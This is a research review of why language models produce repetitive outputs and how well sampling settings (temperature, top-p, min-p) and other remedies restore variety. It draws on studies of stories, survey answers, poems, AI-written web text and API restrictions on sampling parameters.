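*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested every combination of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and four top-p values from 0.85 to 1 on three versions of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Each version wrote two stories for each of 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, which also supplied stories by people. A small judge model, trained on GPT-5's judgements, then compared a reference story with two others written for the same prompt and picked the one with the more similar narrative. The self-similarity score is the share of cases in which the judge picked the story from the same source as the reference, when one of the two was from that source.

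Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature had a large effect only on the supervised fine-tuned version, whose self-similarity fell from 99.2 per cent at T = 0.2 to 76.9 per cent at T = 1.0. Self-similarity barely changed in the other two versions. Even at T = 1.0, the judge rarely rated the fine-tuned model's stories as closer to a human story than to another model's, so the extra variety did not make them much more like human writing.

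The flat scores after DPO and reinforcement learning are weaker evidence than they seem. The score stays near 100 as long as a model's stories resemble one another more than they resemble the alternatives, even if the stories become more varied. The judge also agreed with human annotators only 77 per cent of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel left out the base model because it did not write coherent stories, so the sweep has no baseline from before post-training.

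*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured variety directly, using the World Values Survey. A model received a description of a real respondent, about 60 words long, and had to predict the number that person would choose on a scale. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers, so a spread of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the real ones. The temperature sweep covered two DPO models trained further on survey data, with 10,000 predictions at each temperature.

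| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, spread | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Tulu 3 70B, answers changed since T = 0 | – | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, spread | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, answers changed since T = 0 | – | 3.8% | 5.0% | 7.1% |

Accuracy hardly changed either. Some of the small changes are noise, since two runs of Qwen differed in 1.3 per cent of answers even at T = 0.

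If only 3.7 per cent of answers change at T = 1, Tulu must give its most likely answer a probability of about 96 per cent on average. Nearly all of the remaining spread therefore comes from differences between the descriptions rather than from chance. This is good evidence that a low temperature did not cause the collapse.

Ziaei notes that temperatures above 1, top-p and min-p remain untested on these models, so this result is not evidence that higher temperatures would fail. If every prediction were a choice between two answers with probabilities of 96 and 4 per cent at T = 1, the second answer would appear 17 per cent of the time at T = 2 and 26 per cent at T = 3. Higher temperatures would probably increase the spread, but the added answers would come from the model's second choices, which may not match what real respondents said.

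### Digits, book reviews and programs

Asking a model for a random digit is a simple test of higher temperatures because every digit is an acceptable answer. *B-score* (2025) describes repeatedly asking GPT-4o for a random digit at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. At T = 0, the model always gave the same answer. At T = 1.5, it still chose 7 about 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected if all digits were equally likely.

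Raising the temperature did help. If the other nine digits shared the remaining 60 per cent equally, the model had five effective choices at T = 1.5. The temperature formula implies that it would have had only 2.5 at T = 1. Raising the temperature further would help less. On the same assumption, the digit 7 would still come up 30 per cent of the time at T = 2.

Wu and colleagues tried higher temperatures on writing book reviews, a task where quality can suffer. They took 742 books with ten human reviews each from Goodreads and had models write up to ten reviews per book, at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 and top-p values from 0.90 to 1.00. A classifier scored each review as positive or negative, and the researchers averaged the scores for each book.

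Only 2.8 per cent of the books averaged above 0.95 in the human reviews. At T = 1.2 without a cutoff, 82.1 per cent did so in reviews from Llama-2-13b-chat, compared with 5.9 per cent in reviews from the base version of the same model. Both versions used the same sampling settings, so the settings cannot account for the difference. With the plain request for a review, every book averaged above 0.95 in the reviews from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

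Higher temperatures and looser cutoffs narrowed the gap with the human reviews, but it was still large even at T = 1.5. The table gives the percentage of reviews from Llama-2-13b-chat that were valid, which Wu and colleagues defined as having a perplexity of at most 20.

| Temperature | Top-p 0.90 | Top-p 0.95 | Top-p 0.98 | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
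| 1.5 | 99.4 | 93.0 | 74.3 | 51.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that T = 1.5 is too random for practical use. Their figures support this only for loose top-p cutoffs, since 99.4 per cent of the reviews were valid with top-p 0.90. The perplexity filter may also have discarded some unusual but coherent reviews, which would make the gain in variety look smaller. However, the rejected examples they print are rambling and ungrammatical.

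They also tried lowering the temperature steadily from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. This was meant to vary the opening, on which everything later depends, and then let the model write normally. This schedule produced less variety in sentiment and topic than a constant temperature of 1.2.

Wu and colleagues compared 20 correct human solutions to each of 100 easy competitive programming problems with 20 correct solutions from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet. A plagiarism detector found no similarity among the human solutions but a great deal among the models' solutions, which also used a narrower range of algorithms. Because the comparison included only correct programs, the models' greater accuracy doesn't explain the narrowing. Changing temperature and top-p made little difference, but the experiment didn't test temperatures above 1.

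### Sameness in descriptions of social groups

Temperature can also fail when outputs are similar for reasons other than low randomness in token sampling. Language models tend to write more similar texts about some social groups than about others, a pattern called homogeneity bias. In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) used 200 prompt templates to ask six models for 30-word stories about Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In five models, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people. In a different set of five, stories about women were more alike than stories about men.

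If narrower next-token probabilities made the stories about some groups more uniform, the models should be more certain of each word when they write about those groups. Lee and Jeon recorded the 20 most likely tokens at every position and calculated two measures of uncertainty, entropy and the chance that two sampled tokens differ (one minus the collision probability). Neither measure differed significantly between men and women in any model. Differences by race appeared in only some models and were not all in the same direction. In GPT-4o mini, for example, average entropy was about 0.82, and the estimated effect of race was 0.005, with a standard error of 0.011.

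Lee and Jeon use this result to explain Lee's earlier finding that homogeneity bias persisted when the temperature changed. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for all groups by the same rule. If the models are about equally uncertain when writing about each group, there is no reason to expect a higher temperature to close the gap in homogeneity between groups.

The experiment concerns that gap rather than total variety, so temperature could make every group's stories more diverse and still leave the bias in place. Averaging over all positions could also hide a difference at one important word. If a model nearly always writes Black women as nurses, the low entropy at the profession word hardly affects the average over 40 tokens, even though the profession shapes the whole story.

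### The case for min-p

Supporters of sampling can object that these sweeps mostly used plain temperature or top-p, which work badly at high temperatures. In the earlier long-tail example, bad tokens hold 39 per cent of the probability at T = 1.5. Top-p 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until they total at least 90 per cent, so it has to include some bad ones, which make up 32 per cent of the probability it keeps. Min-p keeps only tokens that are at least a set fraction as likely as the top token. With a fraction of 0.1, it would exclude every bad token in that example up to a temperature of about 5.4.

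Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved. The model solved 84.9 per cent at T = 0.

| Temperature | No cutoff | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| 1.0 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 48.4 | 67.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

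A fraction of 0.1 seems to do even better, but the paper prints the same three scores for two different Llama models at high temperatures, which is probably a copying error.

Min-p clearly makes high temperatures less damaging, but at T = 1.5 the model still lost more than 17 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Mistral 7B at T = 3 scored 24.6 per cent with min-p and 0.5 per cent with top-p. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so min-p kept the model producing usable answers but did not necessarily keep its knowledge intact.

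Because accuracy doesn't show whether answers varied, Nguyen and colleagues also measured the entropy of Mistral 7B's correct arithmetic answers in an embedding space, using 20 settings each for min-p and top-p. Min-p gave better combinations of accuracy and diversity than top-p. This is the most relevant result in min-p's favour, because the diversity measure counts only correct answers.

GPT-4 Turbo judged stories written under various sampling settings against stories from plain sampling at T = 1. The best setting, min-p 0.1 at T = 1.5, won 56.5 per cent of about 700 comparisons. In a repeat with another random seed, it won 52.9 per cent, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the true advantage may be small or absent. Top-p 0.9 at the same temperature won only 2 per cent of 97 comparisons. In a separate test by Ilya Gusev, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, min-p at T = 1.5 scored 62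 and the baseline at T = 1 scored 51.5.

The team also recruited people who used language models several times a week. The 54 who passed attention checks rated, from 1 to 10, sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B. The table gives the average quality rating, then the average diversity rating, in the looser of the two conditions.

| Temperature | No cutoff | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
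| 1 | 7.96, 7.66 | 7.67, 7.04 | 8.02, 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85, 7.57 | 7.75, 7.66 | 7.98, 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83, 7.43 | 7.11, 7.49 | 7.57, 7.66 |

Min-p has the highest average in every row, but most of the differences are small. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 under min-p increased the diversity rating by only 0.22, about the standard error of each rating. Everyone rated the same three stories for each setting, so one unusual set could shift the result.

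The ratings without a cutoff are also suspiciously high. At T = 3 with no cutoff, readers gave the stories almost 7 out of 10, but the closely related Llama 3.1 70B solved only 0.08 per cent of the arithmetic problems, which suggests that its text had become incoherent. Some other filter may have been active when the team generated the stories.

### The dispute over min-p

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined this evidence and concluded that min-p does not improve quality, diversity, or the trade-off between them. They found that the first version of the min-p paper had left out the ratings for sampling without a cutoff, which were a third of all the scores collected. It had also pooled every condition into one statistical test, including a condition with top-p set to 0.1. Such a strict cutoff makes a model's answers nearly identical, and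 readers rated the diversity of those stories at about 2.

The critics instead ran 12 tests on the looser condition, comparing min-p with each alternative at each temperature. Min-p was significantly better in five. After a correction for the number of tests, only one result remained significant, in which min-p had higher quality than sampling without a cutoff at T = 3.

Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is that min-p was tuned more than the other methods, which gave it more chances to produce a high score by luck. In the creative writing test, it had about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. To make the comparison fair, they ran nine models on GSM8K, in base and post-trained versions, with 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, six cutoff values for each truncation rule and three seeds. They compared the best score each rule reached from an equal number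 of randomly chosen settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. When they repeated the experiment with a different prompt format, min-p beat the other methods in 2 of 12 models.

This sweep compares the rules by GSM8K accuracy, which does not measure variety, and lets each rule use its best temperature. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, the rules perform almost equally at the low temperatures where arithmetic scores are highest. Someone who raises the temperature to get more variety needs to know how the rules compare at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit there, but they stress that absolute performance is much worse.

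Nguyen and colleagues answered in a revised version of the paper, adding the missing ratings and withdrawing a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They defend comparisons at a fixed temperature by arguing that users normally choose one. They also ran a second human study, with complete stories and less extreme top-p values, and report that it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues argue from the same data that min-p led only in conditions where its quality and diversity ratings were lower than under other settings, so a reader who wanted both high quality and high diversity would have no reason to choose those conditions.

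The two sides disagree more about which settings to compare than about the data. At a temperature of 1.5 or 2, min-p is a better cutoff than top-p, but there is only weak evidence that temperatures this high produce better or more varied stories than a temperature of 1.

### Cutoffs that ignore the temperature

Min-p still lets in more tokens as the temperature rises. When it follows temperature, as in most software, it keeps a token only if:

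p(i) / p(top) ≥ m^T

Here m is the chosen fraction, and all probabilities are those at T = 1. With m = 0.1, sampling at T = 1 keeps only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the top token, while sampling at T = 3 keeps tokens down to a thousandth as likely. This is why the choice of m matters so much at high temperatures. At T = 3, Llama 3.1 70B solved 61 per cent of the arithmetic problems with m = 0.2 and 6 per cent with m = 0.05. A higher m admits fewer alternatives, and Nguyen and colleagues note that high values usually reduce diversity.

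In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues describe this sensitivity to temperature as a shared weakness of top-k, top-p and min-p. Top-nσ instead keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Changing the temperature scales the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature. Raising the temperature only makes the probabilities of those tokens more even. Ding and colleagues object that the standard deviation depends on the whole vocabulary, including tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens. Their own method, min-k, searches for the cutoff among the top candidates.

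Applying min-p before temperature also prevents temperature from changing which tokens can be sampled, and Nguyen and colleagues used that order in their first human study. All these rules keep only the model's top-ranked tokens, so none can include a good token without also including the bad ones ranked above it.

### How much variety temperature buys

How much extra randomness harms the output depends on the task. Raising T from 0 to 1 does little harm in creative writing. GPT-4 Turbo chose the T = 0 stories in 46.6 per cent of comparisons, within the margin of error of an even split. The same change lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost ten percentage points in arithmetic, where one wrong token can spoil a solution. Above T = 1, the harm in both tasks depends heavily on the cutoff.

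How much diversity a higher temperature adds depends mainly on how much probability the model already gives to alternative outputs. The fine-tuned OLMo model gave them enough for its stories to diverge by T = 1, and GPT-4o gave other digits enough to name them at T = 1.5. Tulu gave alternative survey answers almost no probability, so its answers barely varied at T = 1. Yun and colleagues found that sampling inside a chat template reduces the gain in diversity further.

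Models that tolerate high temperatures well may benefit least from them. At T = 1.2 without any cutoff, GPT-4's book reviews were all valid, but for nearly every book they were still all positive. Concentrated probabilities could explain both results, since they make both mistakes and differing opinions unlikely.

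## Observation: sameness in deployed models and in published text

Most of the experiments above used open models with fewer than 10 billion weights, because researchers could inspect and retrain them. The most widely used models belong to companies that keep the weights and training data private. Outsiders can study these models only by prompting them and comparing the answers, or by looking for model-written text on the web.

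### One request, many models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for the motto of a social media page about success. They discuss 25 of the models in detail, including models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They measured how similar two answers were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

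In 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The average between DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

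T = 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged and top-p 0.9 removes the least likely tokens, so these settings are not "maximally aggressive", as Jiang and colleagues call them. They also tried min-p 0.1 at T = 2, which does favour variety. The share of similarity scores above 0.8 fell to 61.2 per cent, so most of the similarity remained.

### How similar is too similar

The only reference point for these scores was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is close to zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and some vocabulary. They measured how similar two answers are when they express different ideas, using answers from 43 of the original models. A language model sorted some answers by idea, and a clustering program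 grouped a larger set by embedding.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |

A score of 0.8 is therefore much weaker evidence of repetition than it first appears. Schaeffer and colleagues still find an effect, because 61.2 per cent is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. That ratio may be unreliable, because *Artificial Hivemind* describes the 61.2 per cent as a share of pairs, but its main test counted averages over 50 answers, and the min-p test used the same set-up. The current version of the paper says that unrelated answers only show the scale and are not a matched baseline.

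Counting ideas gives clearer evidence. In the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues, metaphors about time from 25 models seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models and used a language model to label the metaphors in each answer. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used a river. The chance that two of these answers use the same metaphor is therefore at least 72 per cent, which gives at most 1.4 effective choices.

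The critics are right that the answers do not form two main groups, but the answers have one dominant metaphor, which is even narrower than two groups. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tested, so this example overstates how narrow the models are in general.

The 15 models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all 12 topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the newer models show no clear improvement on this measure. The set did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" but gives no rate.

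Neither study compared the models with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers to three prompts from online workers, but left the set out because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### What one user's settings can change

Sampling settings act on one model's answers to one user. Suppose that 1,000 people each ask for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compare time to a river. If one user finds settings that give an original metaphor, that user gets a better answer, but the other 999 people's answers stay the same. The 1,000 answers form 499,500 pairs, and changing one answer affects only 999 of them, or 0.2 per cent.

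Changing everyone's settings would do more, but different models' outputs would still tend to be similar. If "river" is the most likely word at the same point in a sentence for two models, it remains the most likely for both at any temperature. Less common choices also overlap. Thieves and weavers appeared as less common metaphors in both the 15 models and the 43 older ones, though the two sets had no models in common. Extra randomness would therefore often lead users of different products to the same second choices.

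### A million poems

The metaphor test repeats one request, so it cannot show whether a model repeats itself when the requests differ. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* tested this with 16 open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. It paired 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write one prompt per pair, for a total of 70,680 prompts. Each of the 16 tested models answered every prompt once, producing about 1.13 million poems.

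Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, whatever the topic. Other patterns were specific to particular models. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66 per cent of its poems. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent, while no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. Ministral models opened 16.8 per cent of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Eleven models titled a total of 1,219 poems "The Weight of Light" without being prompted for titles.

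The rhymes were similarly concentrated. Depending on the model, the most common 1 per cent of rhyming pairs accounted for 31 to 50 per cent of all uses, compared with 12 per cent in a set of 1,442 published poems by people. Part of that gap comes from the size of the collections. A larger collection contains many more pairs that occur only once or twice, so its top 1 per cent includes more of the common pairs. The human poems also covered a different mix of forms and topics.

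Variety depended on the poetic form and the model. The study measured overlap as the number of content words that two poems share, divided by the number of distinct content words in the two combined. Haiku on the same topic had the highest average overlap, at 0.159, and couplets the lowest, at 0.082. The two OLMo models repeated themselves least and the two smallest Qwen3 models most. Larger models used more distinct rhymes, but even the smallest rhyme vocabulary contained 3,794 words.

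The researchers conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning that they can produce varied poems but seldom do. The long list of rare words supports this, but a user who reads ten poems will see few of them. Some of the rare words are also mistakes. OLMo wrote "unwavsystem" for "unwav'ring", apparently because it drew the token "system" in place of an apostrophe. A higher temperature would make both unusual rhymes and such errors more common. The study used each model's default settings, so it doesn't show the effect of changing the temperature.

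### Which products still accept the settings

People who run open models on their own machines control the sampling settings. By late 2026, several companies had removed or restricted these settings for developers who pay to use their models through a programming interface. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values cause the request to fail. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives exact limits for the previous version on Amazon's cloud service.

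OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests to GPT-6 models unless they turn reasoning off, which its two most capable GPT-6 models do not allow. According to a post on software developer Vincent Schmalbach's website, Google's guide for two Gemini models states that they ignore these settings. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, uses fixed values for them in Kimi K2.6.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p |
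|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Omit | Omit |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon's cloud | 1.0 or unset | 0.99 or unset |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | With reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Ignored |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fixed | Fixed at 0.95 |

Users of the most capable Claude and GPT-6 models therefore cannot remedy sameness by raising the temperature. The Gemini rule is the easiest to miss, because a request with a high temperature still succeeds and the developer may believe the setting worked. On the GPT-6 models that still accept sampling settings, developers have to turn off reasoning to use them, and the loss in quality may outweigh the gain in variety.

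The limits on Claude Fable 5.1 have one advantage for anyone who uses it to write training data, because they rule out the low temperatures that sharpen a model's probabilities in every round of a training loop. Kimi K2.6's fixed top-p of 0.95 still cuts off part of the tail of the distribution in each round.

Developers can also sometimes vary a model's answer by writing its first few words, but Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that do this.

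### How much of the web models have written

Machine-written web pages could carry one model's habits into the next model's training data. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such pages are. They drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots that Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, made between January 2021 and July 2026. They used the detector Open Pangram to score each page from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (written by AI), and counted pages that scored at least 0.2 towards their estimate.

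In July 2026, 10 per cent of sampled web pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The figure was 35 per cent among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the 2026 samples, the share was about 9 per cent on .com sites, 5 per cent on .org sites and 1 per cent on .edu and .gov sites.

The 35 per cent figure is less certain because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, so it comes from at most about 1,500 pages, which may not be typical of the web. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports 35 per cent for newly published websites, using sites from the Internet Archive. The Pew figure covers everything dated since late 2022, so the match is partly a coincidence.

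The detector sometimes flags human writing as AI-generated and sometimes misses AI-generated text. According to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods, Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT's release, and nearly all of those were probably false alarms. If that rate still holds and the detector misses no AI-generated text, the true share in July 2026 was about 9 per cent.

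The Pew team also ran 62,370 pages through the same company's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96 per cent of them. Most of that agreement would occur by chance, because both detectors label most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team had chosen the 0.2 threshold to match the commercial detector, so this was not an independent test. It also does not measure how often both detectors miss machine-written pages.

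Some features of AI writing have spread too. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026, and the combined frequency of a list of words typical of AI writing, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0. Most of the rise in those words came in the first year, when the detector flagged few pages. Early 2023 is a weak baseline because few of the pages in those snapshots could have been written since the release. Word counts are also weak evidence of whether the web covers a narrower range of ideas.

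These shares of synthetic text are too small for chance losses alone to cause severe collapse. In the counting model with 100 equally likely names and 1,000 examples per generation, a loop whose data is 35 per cent synthetic keeps about 90 effective names, compared with 91 when all the data is real. This fits the experiments in which including some human text in every round prevented most of the loss.

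Assistants' text is usually less varied than human text from the start, contrary to the assumption in the counting model. Suppose that people compared time to a river 30 per cent of the time and assistants did so 80 per cent of the time. In a collection that was 35 per cent machine-written, the comparison would appear 47.5 per cent of the time, even before any model was trained on that collection. A company's training set may have a larger or smaller share of machine-written text than the web, because developers filter out some pages and add synthetic text.

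### Causes that observation cannot separate

Any of several causes could produce the similarity between companies' models. The models may have learned from the same human text, where some answers are already common. They may have learned from one another's outputs, either through web pages or because developers used another company's model to write examples. Their raters may also share a preference for typical text. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination by synthetic text as possible causes, but leave the question open because the companies do not disclose how they trained the models.

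Open models allow better tests, such as the comparison of Olmo 3 before and after each step of post-training. Outsiders have no earlier versions of most commercial models to compare, and they often can't see the token probabilities. OpenAI, for example, tells developers not to request them when reasoning is on. Outsiders then have to estimate the probabilities from samples, and 50 samples have a 61 per cent chance of missing an answer that the model gives 1 per cent of the time. An answer missing from the samples may therefore be one the model has lost or one it gives only rarely.

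A training loop that runs through the web should make later models more alike, so a trend over time could be evidence of one. The averages from 2025 and 2026 are both around 0.8, but the two studies used different requests and models. Even a clear rise would not prove that a loop was responsible, because companies changed their post-training methods over the same period.

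## Trials of other remedies: prompts, mixed models and changes in training

Temperature and the usual cutoffs leave the model's ranking of next tokens unchanged, and several companies no longer let users adjust these settings. Other remedies change the ranking by giving the model a different context, adding a second model or altering the weights. They usually take more resources than adjusting a sampling setting, so a fair trial has to compare them with a well-chosen temperature on both diversity and quality.

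### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling to counter the effects of raters' preference for typical text. The user asks the model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. The prompt can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. Lowering that threshold makes the answers more varied without changing the sampling settings.

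When a model is asked for five jokes instead of one, its most likely reply is a list rather than a single joke. Even if the model has collapsed so far that it writes the same five different jokes every time, a user who picks one at random can get any of the five instead of always the same one. Asking for probabilities should also bring the list closer to what the base model learned. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states this way, its average probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a public collection of training text.

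The method produced poems, stories and jokes with 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of those from a direct request. In Tulu 3 70B after DPO, it kept 67 per cent of the base model's diversity on poems, compared with 24 per cent for a direct request. The weights therefore still held much of the variety, but a direct request rarely produced it.

People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

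| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list produced 93 per cent of the gain, but for stories it produced almost none. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also questions the value of the probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the answers within 100 attempts when simply asked for all of them, compared with 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Most of that gap arose because the original prompt put its instruction in the system message. When the plain request was put there too, it covered 76.3 per cent.

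The basic method lowered a judge model's quality scores, especially for smaller models. A variant in which the model reasons before writing the list avoided this loss in larger models. Very long lists also reduce quality, and the model has to generate five answers even when the user needs only one.

### Using a random string to choose

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. To choose among five options, for example, the model can add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after dividing by five. The model's preference for particular answers should affect the string less than it would affect a direct choice.

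The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Suppose there are M options, where M is a prime number, and let d be the share of probability that would have to move to make each character's remainder perfectly even. If the n characters are independent, the same measure for the final choice is at most:

distance from an even choice ≤ (√(M − 1) / 2) × (2d)^n

With five options and d = 0.3, ten characters reduce the distance to 0.6 per cent or less. The formula gives no such guarantee if d is 0.5 or more. A second theorem covers characters that depend on earlier ones, but it requires a more complicated calculation than a sum.

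In one test, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose one of nine words, with a 36 per cent chance for one word and 8 per cent for each of the others. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between its choices and these probabilities, which is zero when the two match, fell from 0.138 to 0.018. A random number generator had a divergence of 0.014 with the same number of draws.

The method also helped with open-ended requests. On NoveltyBench, a set of requests that each have many good answers, DeepSeek-R1 gave 6.19 distinct answers out of eight, compared with 4.70 when the prompt only asked for diversity. The model usually wrote a list of candidates and used the string to pick one. This can make the choice more even, but the model still can't pick an idea it didn't list.

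Models with fewer than about 8 billion weights may get the arithmetic wrong, and some larger ones use only the first character of the random string. Longer reasoning makes the choice more random but takes more computation. The method works with reasoning models that have no temperature setting. Identical requests still need separate random seeds, however, or the model may write the same string each time. Supplying a new random string with each request also worked, though less well when the target probabilities were uneven.

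### Reasoning in other languages

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had models reason in one language and answer in English. They began the reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" and the answer with a statement that it would be in English. This requires control over the first words of both the reasoning and the answer, which open models allow.

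They took 15 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench requests at T = 0.6, using a classifier to decide which answers were distinct. The table gives distinct answers as a percentage of all answers. In the last column, the model reasoned in a different language each time.

| Model | English | Average of 14 other languages | All 15 languages mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 | 36.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
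| Qwen3-32B | 35.0 | 40.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.3 | 46.0 | 52.1 |

For Qwen3-8B, mixing languages raised the number of distinct answers from about 4.3 to 6.6 out of 15. Answers tended to vary most in languages whose internal activations differed most from those for English. Reasoning in another language lowered quality by an average of 1.0 to 2.2 points out of 100, as scored by GPT-4o mini. The drop was larger for some combinations of model and language, such as 6.7 points for the DeepSeek model in Hebrew.

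Xu and Zhang also tested the models on multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey. Mixing languages raised Qwen3-8B's entropy score from 40.0 to 59.0 out of 100, while asking for novel answers raised it to 52.7. For Qwen3-32B, asking for novel answers gave the higher score, 53.4 against 50.4 for mixing languages. Any extra spread in the answers raises the score, so a higher score doesn't mean the answers came closer to those of real respondents.

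### Combining two models

A base model usually produces more varied text, while its post-trained version follows instructions better. Mixing their next-token probabilities can change how the tokens rank, which adjusting the temperature cannot do. Suppose the post-trained model gives "river" a probability of 95 per cent and "mirror" 5 per cent, while the base model gives them 30 and 70 per cent. A mixture with 80 per cent of the weight on the base model gives "river" 43 per cent and "mirror" 57 per cent.

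The same mixture would also reproduce more of the base model's mistakes. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* combines the two kinds of model during text generation. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, describe that method as trading off diversity against instruction following. The method requires access to both models, which rules out most commercial assistants.

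Another option is to train a router that chooses a model for each request, as in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*. Different companies' models are similar, which limits how much variety this can add.

### Preserving variety through post-training

Springer and colleagues found that larger base models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families wrote more varied stories, while their larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. Their remedy separates the choice of subject from the writing of the answer. If z is a plan that includes the topic and setting, the probability of an answer y is:

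P(y) = Σ R(z) × Q(y | z)

R(z) is the probability of plan z, and Q(y | z) is the probability of answer y given that plan. Ordinary fine-tuning fits both to the example answers, so a narrow set of examples also narrows the range of plans. Annotation-anchored training is meant to change Q while leaving R as it was.

During pretraining, another model adds short tags before each passage for features such as topic, location and people. The new model learns to write tags and then matching text. The post-training examples also have tags, but training doesn't penalize errors on those tags, so it doesn't directly teach the model to prefer the examples' subjects. The finished model writes its own tags before each answer, and the user receives only the answer.

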